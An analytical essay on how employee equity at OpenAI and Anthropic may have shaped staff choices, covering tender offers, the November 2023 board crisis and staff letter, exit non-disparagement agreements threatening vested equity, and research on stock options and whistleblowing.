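Ghaffary cites an anonymous person close to that deal who said the shortfall could mean that staff believed in the long-term viability of the business. That is a natural reading, especially at Anthropic, where employees who sold in May 2025 did so at a valuation of $61.5 billion and nine months later could see colleagues being offered a price based on $350 billion. After that, even someone with no strong view of the company might hesitate to sell.

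But an employee could also have held on because she expected an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic had recently taken steps towards one when the 2026 sale began. She could turn down the tender and still have a chance to sell later, perhaps at a better price. The November offering valued Anthropic at more than four times the tender's valuation, although the price per share rose by less because new shares had been issued in between. This explanation fits OpenAI less well. Its staff held back in October 2025 with no listing date in sight, though they could reasonably expect another tender.

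Taxes gave staff another reason to wait. Holding shares postpones the tax bill, and someone who has recently exercised options may qualify for the lower capital-gains rate by waiting. Donating shares can save more, because American donors can generally deduct the gift and avoid tax on the gain. According to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*, some of the people who sold $30 million in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, investment accounts for money committed to charity. Taxes better explain why someone might sell a bit less, or a bit later, than why she would sell nothing, since she will owe tax whenever she sells.

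OpenAI's $30 million limit on each seller makes the totals harder to interpret. About one in eight sellers reached it, and some probably wanted to sell more. The shortfall must have come largely from people below the limit, who may have decided that a few million dollars was enough for now.

At Anthropic, the best explanation seems to be the approaching IPO, along with some confidence in the price, since employees who expected the shares to fall would have little reason to wait for a listing. If so, the tender probably reduced the most optimistic employees' stakes the least, because they had the least reason to sell. Those employees may also be the most inclined to press ahead with new models regardless of what they own, so it is hard to separate the influence of their shares from that of their beliefs.

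### Where OpenAI's public offering stands

OpenAI confidentially filed for an IPO in June 2026, having at first aimed to list as early as September. According to the research firm PitchBook, cited by Mint, Altman leaned towards September, at a valuation of $1 trillion, while Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, preferred to wait until 2027. Walter notes that some observers took the August buyback as a sign that a listing was not close. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reports that Friar told employees that month that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner.

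By the start of December OpenAI was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. In September it had sought to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It had since cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and still had not closed the round. Two investors thought that in a poor market OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026). Staff who kept their shares in August could still come out ahead below that valuation, since the buyback valued the company at $852 billion.

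In his June message to staff, Altman said that waiting to list could be better if OpenAI seemed close to a rapid takeoff in which AI systems create new AI systems, but acknowledged that the cost of computing could force the company to list sooner. Tenders make a delay easier for employees to accept, but they bring in no new capital. Ken Smythe, who runs a firm that deals in private shares, told The Information that they are "just a release valve for liquidity" and do not remove the incentive to list.

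## The pending share sale in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, staff were a few weeks away from selling some of their profit participation units at a valuation of $86 billion. By the following Tuesday night, nearly all of them had threatened to leave, and the board had agreed to take Altman back. If large financial stakes lead employees to force a board to reverse a decision, the effect should be easiest to see in this case, but it is hard to isolate because the staff had several other reasons to want Altman back.

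### The crisis and the sale, day by day

The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the tender, which was in its final stages when the crisis began, according to The Information. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, gave the beginning of December as the tender's end date. The middle column of the table below draws mainly on court filings that GeekWire examined. The last column draws on The Information and on a Bloomberg report that the South China Morning Post published as *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

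| Date | The board, the staff and Microsoft | The share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman and several researchers resign. | Private trading in OpenAI's shares dries up. |
| Saturday 18 November | Employees publicly back Altman. Microsoft prepares a subsidiary that could employ him. | Some would-be sellers expect the tender to fail. By night it looks safer. |
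| Sunday 19 November | The board appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. | — |
| Monday 20 November | More than 700 employees sign a letter telling the directors to resign. | Thrive presses ahead on the assumption that Altman will return. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Microsoft publicly promises to match pay. The board agrees to Altman's return. | — |
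| After Altman's return | A new board takes over, with one of the old directors. | The tender is back on track. |
| Early 2024 | — | The investors complete the purchase. |

The sale's prospects changed with Altman's. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. That night the tender appeared safe because staff were trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, with both men apparently on their way to Microsoft, Shontell wrote that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive had not yet wired any money. None of these reports mentions a contract clause tied to Altman, but employees who followed the news could see that their payout probably depended on him.

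Few terms of the sale are known. After Altman's return, The Information reported that investors led by Thrive would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, from employees or other investors. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million before the firing. Former employees could apparently take part, since three had planned to. The reports do not give the eligibility rule for current staff or a limit on how much each could sell. OpenAI may not yet have applied its later two-year rule.

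The final valuation is uncertain. ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the sale went through at the original valuation after a delay caused by Altman's removal. Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*, citing The New York Times, gives $80 billion. If the lower figure is right, sellers got about 7 per cent less than they had expected in November. Either figure is roughly three times the $27 billion valuation of the sale that ended early in 2023.

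### The letter

Employees were preparing their letter before Monday. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes 78 text messages between Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. The messages became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

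In the letter, staff accused the directors of having "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company" and said they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to" leave for Microsoft (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*), wording that did not commit anyone to resigning. The passages that newspapers quoted do not mention the share sale.

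Murati signed first. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman three days earlier.

Signatures came in quickly on Monday. Fox Business reported that more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed, or about 65 per cent. Vance, Ludlow and Savov gave about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, and the South China Morning Post's later version of the Bloomberg story gave more than 700. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave more than 730. Field puts the final count above 750, at least 97 per cent of the staff.

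Accounts of who wrote the letter differ. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that it was drafted by a group of longtime employees who had the most influence and the most money at stake. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped. Both could be true, and in either case people with a lot to lose financially shaped the demand that everyone else signed, though the other signers may not have shared their motives.

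### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft's offer developed over several days. On Saturday its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to support Altman in whatever way he needed. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues. On Monday the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". It was only on Tuesday that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match the compensation of everyone who resigned, according to the chronology in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* (Siegler).

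Most of the people who signed on Monday had been told that a job was waiting, but Microsoft had made no public commitment about pay. Marc Benioff also offered researchers jobs at Salesforce that would match their "full cash & equity", Fortune (2023) reported. In television interviews early that week, Nadella left open whether staff would move to Microsoft at all, calling it a decision for OpenAI's management and employees, The Decoder reports.

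Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units included. GeekWire instead describes the $25 billion as enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity. According to The American Bazaar's account of the 2026 trial, Nadella testified that hiring Altman and his team would have cost nearly the same amount.

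Whether Microsoft replaced vested units as well as unvested ones would have mattered a great deal to long-serving staff. If it replaced only unvested units, an engineer with $5 million vested and $1 million unvested would have received $1 million of new stock and kept $5 million of claims on a company that had just lost nearly all its employees. Lightcap's higher figure includes Sutskever's vested units, so the executives at least considered paying for those too. Scott's public promise, as reported, covered "compensation" without specifying whether that included vested units.

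### The case that money mattered

The financial press noticed the sale at once. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's meltdown*, wrote that Altman's departure could cost employees "the chance of a spectacular payout". Shontell also thought staff had a lot to lose if Altman stayed at Microsoft. Both described these potential losses but had not asked staff why they signed the open letter.

Business Insider interviewed current and former employees in December. According to Wccftech's summary of the interviews, staff described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff to get Altman reinstated. One major reason they did not want to go was that they would have lost their OpenAI equity and the tender offer. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that they disliked Microsoft's corporate culture, which they saw as slow and bureaucratic. According to Best of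 AI, a news-summary site, base salaries typically started at $300,000 and equity packages were worth $2 million over four years. Microsoft had told staff verbally that it would match their compensation, but some thought this unlikely.

These interviews are the best direct evidence that employees were thinking about money. But the interviewees were few and anonymous, and they were explaining why they did not want to work at Microsoft, which is only part of why they wanted Altman back. An employee could have dreaded losing her equity by moving to Microsoft and still have signed the letter because she thought the board had behaved badly.

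Employees' doubts about Microsoft's promise support the financial explanation. The tender gave employees only a weak reason to prefer Altman's return to a job at Microsoft if they fully believed the promise, because they had little to lose by moving, but a much stronger reason if they doubted it. If many staff doubted it, they were threatening a move that they expected to cost them money, in the hope that they would never have to make it.

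If about 400 employees had sold the full $1 billion in shares, they would have received an average of $2.5 million each, more than eight years of the starting base salary. The actual average could have been lower because other investors and former employees could also sell.

Investors also had money at stake, and they pressed for Altman's return. Before the firing, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at valuations above $100 billion, and OpenAI had planned a second tender in early 2024 for its early investors. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board, according to the Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Some venture firms were weighing a lawsuit against the directors, according to *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023). The board might have given way to investors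 and Microsoft even if employees had owned no equity, which makes it harder to credit the outcome to staff equity. But investors could do little with a company whose researchers had left, so the staff's threat to leave was probably the stronger pressure.

### Other reasons to want Altman back

Some employees offered to follow Altman before money could have influenced them much. In an email to colleagues that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman on Friday night to express loyalty and say they would resign. Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job, and The Information had not yet reported that the tender was in doubt, though staff may have guessed. By Saturday night, most employees had publicly supported Altman, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, many by posting hearts on social media.

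Employees risked little by posting a heart or promising to resign, but Brockman actually resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few others. Anyone who left gave up unvested units and had no guarantee of a new job. Brockman's decision is hard to explain by money alone. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath) reports his testimony that when OpenAI was considering a for-profit arm, the mission was his primary motivation and reaching $1 billion was secondary. He quit when staying quiet would have looked like the safer way to protect his stake, though he may have expected the resignations to change the board's mind.

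The directors explained almost nothing at first, which made it easier for employees to stay loyal to Altman. They told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and SemiAnalysis complained that they had not explained themselves even inside the company. They later gave a much fuller account under oath. According to Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another, confirmed a list of incidents, reproduced by Heath, that included Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and his false claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. None of the listed incidents concerned the share sale.

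Staff knew little of this when they signed. Sutskever had made his case against Altman in a 52-page memo, based largely on material from Murati, but the memo went only to the independent directors. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had influenced the decision. Meanwhile, according to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say, "There's been an evil coup." Even an employee with no financial stake could reasonably have sided with a chief executive she liked against directors who would not give their reasons.

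Fear that OpenAI would collapse was also widespread. This explanation is the hardest to separate from money, because a collapse would have destroyed employees' jobs, research and equity together. An employee's statement that she feared a collapse therefore doesn't show which loss worried her most.

It is hard to tell whether Sutskever's equity influenced his decision to sign the letter. He held about $4 billion of vested equity at the time (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*). He later testified that he backtracked and signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Asked in his deposition whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity, he said he was not concerned. That answer alone is weak evidence, because people seldom admit to such a worry under oath. His vote to dismiss Altman is better evidence that he was unconcerned,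 because it put his stake at risk. The vote is weaker evidence if he did not foresee the revolt, and he probably did not, since he thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

Both sides also appealed to the mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for the director of a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but it was unlikely to reassure people who had spent years building that company.

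Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed the letter only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She shared some of the old board's concerns, and Piedmont Exedra reports that she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Murati gave Nadella a more competitive reason to support the team in public, telling him that it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had his own AI company. Fear of strengthening rivals can push a lab towards racing even when equity plays no part.

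Some people also signed because everyone else was signing. Staff told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign the letter. That pressure would have grown as the count rose. Once 750 of 770 people had signed, Altman could easily identify the remaining 20 or so if he returned.

### How many signers could have sold

A signature is weak evidence of motive because signing carried little risk. The letter did not oblige anyone to leave, Microsoft had said it had jobs for everyone, and the board could hardly fire the entire company. An employee with even a mild preference for Altman, for any reason, would probably have signed. A more useful test is whether employees who could not sell in the tender behaved differently from those who could.

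The eligibility rule is not public, but headcounts allow a rough estimate of how many signers could have sold. OpenAI had about 400 employees when the previous tender ended in early 2023, according to The Information. By November it had about 770, so at least 370 had joined since. Under OpenAI's standard terms that year, an employee's first units vested after one year, so these recent hires would have had nothing vested to sell in December unless they had negotiated better terms. At most about 400 current employees could therefore have sold, which means that at least 350 of the 750 signers, or 47 per cent, could not. If OpenAI also required two years' service or two years' ownership, as in later sales, well over half of the signers were probably excluded.

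The same figures show that the two groups signed at similar rates. The assumption most favourable to the view that the sale drove the revolt is that all 20 people who did not sign were recent hires. Even then, 350 of the 370 recent hires (95 per cent) signed despite having nothing to sell, compared with all of the longer-serving employees, who may have had millions of dollars coming.

This counts against the pending sale as the main motive, but much less against equity in general. A recent hire with a $2 million grant would have lost most or all of it if OpenAI had fallen apart, whether or not she could sell in December. The sale was also small beside the staff's total holdings. If Lightcap's $25 billion was the value of their equity, a $1 billion tender would have turned only about 4 per cent of it into cash. (Siegler compares Lightcap's figures with a company valuation of $29 billion, which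 would give the staff nearly everything. That valuation dates from the spring of 2023. At $86 billion, the staff's share comes to about a third, which is far more plausible.)

The revolt would therefore probably have happened without the pending sale. On the first night, employees were already promising to resign. Almost half of the signers could not have sold shares, and the board's silence would have angered employees even if no tender had been pending.

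The sale more plausibly strengthened the employees' campaign. Because of the tender, employees stood to lose a payment they expected within weeks rather than a vague sum on paper, and Thrive's plans made that payment seem to depend on Altman's return. The effect was probably strongest among long-serving employees, who had the most to sell and who, according to Business Insider, wrote the letter. Recent hires may then have followed them for other reasons. The interviews make an effect likely but don't show how large it was. A few more signatures would have made no difference to the board, but an earlier letter or more determined organisers might have.

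A third claim, that the sale gave everyone who could take part a financial stake in undoing the board's decision, needs no evidence about motives. Those employees would probably lose a payment if the directors stood firm and receive it if the directors gave way. Waiting until the tender had closed would have removed this incentive, but most of the staff's equity would still have been at risk. The decision also mattered for the pace of development. Bloomberg's sources said that Altman had clashed with directors over how quickly to develop and sell AI, and the board chose Shear partly because he took AI's dangers seriously. Employees who pushed for Altman's return were therefore helping to bring back the leader who favoured moving faster, even if they wanted only their money or their old boss.

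Records that would help show whether the tender influenced employees' support for the letter almost certainly exist. OpenAI would have needed a list of who was eligible and how much each person could sell, and the letter carried its signers' names. Someone could match these records and compare employees just above the eligibility threshold with those just below it, who would have had similar jobs, friends and beliefs. Since nearly everyone signed in the end, the comparison would have to look at how early they signed, whether they helped organise the letter, and whether they had threatened to resign before Microsoft offered them jobs. Nobody has published such a comparison. Musk's lawsuit has brought out messages and depositions from executives and directors, but very little from the hundreds of ordinary employees who signed the letter.

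## The threat to cancel departing employees' equity

OpenAI's staff won Altman's return in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Few outsiders knew then that OpenAI threatened the equity of employees who left. The following May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. Five days later, in a second report for Vox, she published the underlying documents.

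### What a leaver had to sign

Under the 2023 agreement of OpenAI's holding company, a departing employee who did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost all of her profit participation units, including the vested ones. In a general release, an employee normally gives up the right to sue over anything that happened before she left. A new hire who read that clause would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI free to add other terms.

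In the 2024 version, OpenAI added a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. The employee promised not to make any disparaging statement about OpenAI, its officers, directors or investors to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". She could perhaps have argued that a sober warning about safety was not calculated to harm anyone's reputation, but she would have risked her equity by relying on that argument.

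She also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Piper reports that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. The secrecy made the ban more effective, because outsiders could not tell that former staff had promised to keep quiet.

OpenAI offered the employee nothing new for signing. She only kept the units she had already earned. If OpenAI later proved a breach, it could take those units back and recover its legal fees. A private arbitrator would hear most disputes instead of a court.

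The release made exceptions that let an employee take a complaint to a government agency, help with an investigation, exercise her rights under labour law and disclose sexual harassment. These help an employee who has seen the company break the law, but they are much less useful to one who thinks it is lawfully building something dangerous, because an agency may have no grounds to act on her complaint.

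Employees also had little time to decide. Although the 2023 agreement allowed 60 days, the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven. When one person asked for another week to review it, a company representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

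OpenAI's 2023 agreement gave the company several other powers over people who had left:

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | What the former employee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for not signing | No release within 60 days | All units |
| Cancellation after removal | Misconduct amounting to "cause", a good-faith finding that her membership would seriously harm the company, or certain breaches of the ownership rules | All units |
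| Forced redemption | At any time, at OpenAI's discretion | Future growth, in exchange for the units' fair market value in cash |
| Exclusion from share sales | Whenever the manager chose who could sell | The main way to turn units into cash |

Vox describes the second power more broadly, as a right to wipe out the vested equity of any employee the company terminated. The text is narrower, because termination alone was not enough. But serious harm to the company is a vague ground, and OpenAI could have tried to use it against a public critic.

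### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was an even chance that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do anything a human can do with a computer, would arrive by 2027. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". According to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, he said Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

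Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME reported about $2 million. He wrote in a forum thread that the equity had probably been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and confirmed that they were left with the other 15 per cent, which would be about $300,000 if the equity was worth $1.7 million. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, but was not sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

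After Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources at the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that he had not known about this and should have. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

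The documents in the second report made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that keeping vested units required a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release itself for the company. Altman's signature appeared three times at the end of the 2023 agreement, which contained a clause allowing units to be cancelled. He had the chance to read that clause, but chief executives sign many things they have not read closely. Kwon is harder to excuse because his letter stated the condition in a single plain sentence.

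The dispute over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and about his part in it, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and no court has ruled on his accusation.

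By 23 May 2024, OpenAI had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". This exception may cover few people, but anyone senior enough to get OpenAI to agree not to disparage them in return probably knew a lot about how it made decisions.

No known case contradicts OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo's case does not test the claim, however. If his employment ended in April, his 60 days to sign ran until at least the end of May, and OpenAI had publicly renounced the threat by then. OnLabor writes that OpenAI "initially conditioned" his equity. By the company's account he would have kept it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

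### How a threat can work without being used

Let p be the chance that the company takes an employee's equity if she speaks out, and E the value of that equity. Then:

expected cost of speaking = p × E

Suppose an employee leaves with $1.7 million of vested units and $300,000 of other savings, roughly Kokotajlo's position. If she thinks the chance of enforcement is 10 per cent, the expected cost of speaking is $170,000, and if she thinks it is 1 per cent, the expected cost is still $17,000.

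For most people these figures understate the deterrent, because losing nearly everything hurts disproportionately more than losing a little. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts her equally. On that assumption, the employee would pay about $346,000 to remove the 10 per cent risk, around twice the expected loss. She also gains little by speaking, because she bears all the financial risk and the benefit of a correct warning goes mostly to strangers.

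The threat can work without the company canceling any equity. An employee deciding whether to speak in the spring of 2024 had to guess p from a contract under which refusing to sign reduced her units to zero, and perhaps from an email telling her that the rule applied to everyone. She did not know that OpenAI had never enforced the rule. If everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company never has to decide whether to enforce it. Vox reports that most former employees gave in under the pressure. OpenAI's record of zero cancellations is therefore as consistent with an effective threat as with a clause that the company never meant to use.

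The chance of enforcement probably differed between employees who refused to sign and those who signed but later criticised the company. The 2023 agreement automatically cancelled the units of anyone who refused. If someone signed and then criticised the company, OpenAI had to prove a breach, which risked drawing attention to the criticism and to its own secret contract. Some commenters in the forum thread also doubted that a court would let OpenAI take vested equity from people who refused to sign. A well-advised employee might therefore have put p quite low, but few had time to get good advice in the seven days they were given to decide.

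An employer can also reduce the value of equity without cancelling it. One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and wrote instead that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept every unit, which fits Altman's statement that vested equity was vested equity. But he could not transfer them without the company's consent, and OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so without tenders he might have waited many years for any money.

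This kind of exclusion works like a partial clawback. Suppose the employee with $1.7 million of units thinks that, shut out of tenders, she has an even chance of eventually selling on terms as good as today's and otherwise gets nothing. Her units are then worth $850,000 to her, just as if OpenAI had cancelled half of them. More generally, if q is the fraction of their value that she expects to recover without the tenders:

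expected cost of speaking = p × (1 − q) × E

At a 10 per cent chance of exclusion, that comes to $85,000. In hindsight, exclusion might have cost her nothing, or even made her richer, because OpenAI's share price more than tripled between the late-2024 tender and June 2026. But in May 2024 she would have held units in a loss-making company she had just left, perhaps because she distrusted its judgment, and she would have had no way to reduce her risk.

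### Unequal sale limits

Former OpenAI staff got worse terms than current employees even if they had signed everything the company asked them to and had not criticised it. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two tenders, former staff could sell at most $2 million of equity each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former staff also typically sold months after current employees did.

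A current employee with $10 million of vested units can sell everything in one tender. A former employee with the same amount needs five tenders, or about five years if OpenAI holds one a year, even if the price never rises. If the company collapses after the second tender, the former employee has received $4 million and loses the other $6 million. The lower limit for former employees gave people a reason to stay until the next sale. It did not discourage former employees from criticizing the company, since it applied equally to critics and to people who kept quiet.

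That month OpenAI announced that all sellers would have the same limit and could take part at the same time. It also promised not to force anyone to sell units back at fair market value. Former employees who worked for competitors would no longer be excluded. This last change is hard to reconcile with what a spokesperson had told Vox a few weeks earlier, that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". Perhaps the spokesperson meant only that those allowed to sell got the same price.

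OpenAI kept two advantages for current staff. If employees offered more shares than investors wanted to buy, current staff could sell first, as they did in the sale to SoftBank later that year. OpenAI also left open whether former employees could join its donation rounds, in which staff could give vested equity to charity and get a tax benefit. For someone who planned to give away most of her stake, losing access to those rounds could matter as much as a lower sale limit.

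### Stock options and whistleblowing at other companies

Economists have looked for the same effect in companies that misreported their accounts. Equity can discourage employees there from speaking out even without a contract that forbids criticism, because exposing the fraud would lower the share price and the value of their holdings. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether such companies gave ordinary staff more stock options, and whether the options kept them quiet.

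Their sample came from a Stanford database of shareholder lawsuits. It covered 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, with 1,243 company-years of alleged violations, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The comparison group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

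The trade publication CFO reports that the misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49 per cent of their shares, against 1.62 per cent at the comparison companies. They also granted more options in the years of alleged misreporting than in their other years, an increase that Fortune (2017) puts at 14 per cent.

The comparison among the misreporting companies is more directly relevant to employees' silence. Grants averaged 2.44 per cent of shares at companies where no employee blew the whistle, about 78 per cent more than the 1.37 per cent average at companies where one did.

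This pattern is consistent with options buying silence, but other explanations also fit. Fast-growing companies may both rely on options and face more pressure to exaggerate their results. The paper also found that companies with arrogant cultures were more likely to misreport and to pay in stock, and employees at such companies may be afraid to speak up regardless of what they own. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for further research to rule out alternatives.

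The small sums involved are another reason for doubt. In a company worth $1 billion with 1,000 ordinary employees, the gap of 1.07 percentage points amounts to options on $10,700 of stock each. An employee would gain less than that unless the share price at least doubled. It would be surprising if so little money persuaded many people to hide a fraud, although some employees would have had much larger grants than average. If it did, a threat to $1.7 million should be far more powerful, but otherwise the correlation must have some other cause, and we can learn little about OpenAI from the study.

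An experiment suggests that equity can even encourage people to report fraud. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 participants a fraud scenario. They varied whether the participant's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were valuable (share price above the exercise price) or worthless (share price below it). Participants whose options would vest soon had a stronger intention to report when the options were valuable. The researchers suggest that these participants wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage to the company. When vesting was far off, participants had a stronger intention to report if the options were worthless.

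Some participants may also have been willing to report because they planned to sell their stock first, which would be illegal insider trading. Half of those who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock, if they could, on discovering a fraud. A former OpenAI employee could not sell between tenders. The experiment also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary case, and saying they would report a fraud is easier than risking their savings to do it.

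Neither study tested a contract like OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's release, a critic could lose her whole stake even if her warning was good for the company, unlike with ordinary equity. The case for a silencing effect at OpenAI therefore rests mainly on the contract and on Vox's reporting that most people signed.

### What former staff said once they could speak

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from their promises, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Four other former OpenAI employees signed by name, several current ones endorsed it anonymously, and one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind signed. The signatories asked AI companies to end non-disparagement agreements that covered criticism about risk, to set up anonymous reporting and to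 support open criticism. They also argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

Kokotajlo now said publicly that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. When the board learned of the tests, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. Whoever is right, the public would need to hear claims that commercial pressure had overridden a safety check in order to judge whether a lab was racing. Under the exit papers, Kokotajlo could have lost $1.7 million for making this one.

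So the exit papers could deter former staff from giving warnings of this kind. It is much less certain that the papers made OpenAI develop or release anything faster. The people bound by them had already left and could affect the company's pace only indirectly, by alerting colleagues, journalists or governments. Releasing former staff from non-disparagement also did not lead to many specific disclosures. Perhaps most of them had nothing alarming to disclose. But they also still had to keep details of OpenAI's models and internal procedures confidential, and a company can easily dismiss an accusation without such details.

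Jan Leike's departure is also evidence that the threat didn't silence everyone. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, first announced only that he had resigned. On 17 May, before OpenAI had released anyone, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He may have judged that OpenAI would not dare to punish such a prominent researcher, or he may have cared more about the warning than the money. A junior employee with the same concerns would have had less reason to feel safe speaking out.

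In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities, in part by making them give up their right to a reward. The published release does contain such a waiver, which let the employee give information to an agency but not collect any money that resulted. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Congress created these rewards to offset what whistleblowers stand to lose, but OpenAI's release took away the reward while also putting the employee's equity at risk.

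Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that July that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. On his account, an employee who refused to sign risked only her severance pay. Severance of $100,000, for example, would have been a small fraction of the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo had at stake. But the timing suggests that Anthropic reconsidered only after the scandal at OpenAI, and its agreements could have hidden the reason for someone's silence just as OpenAI's could.

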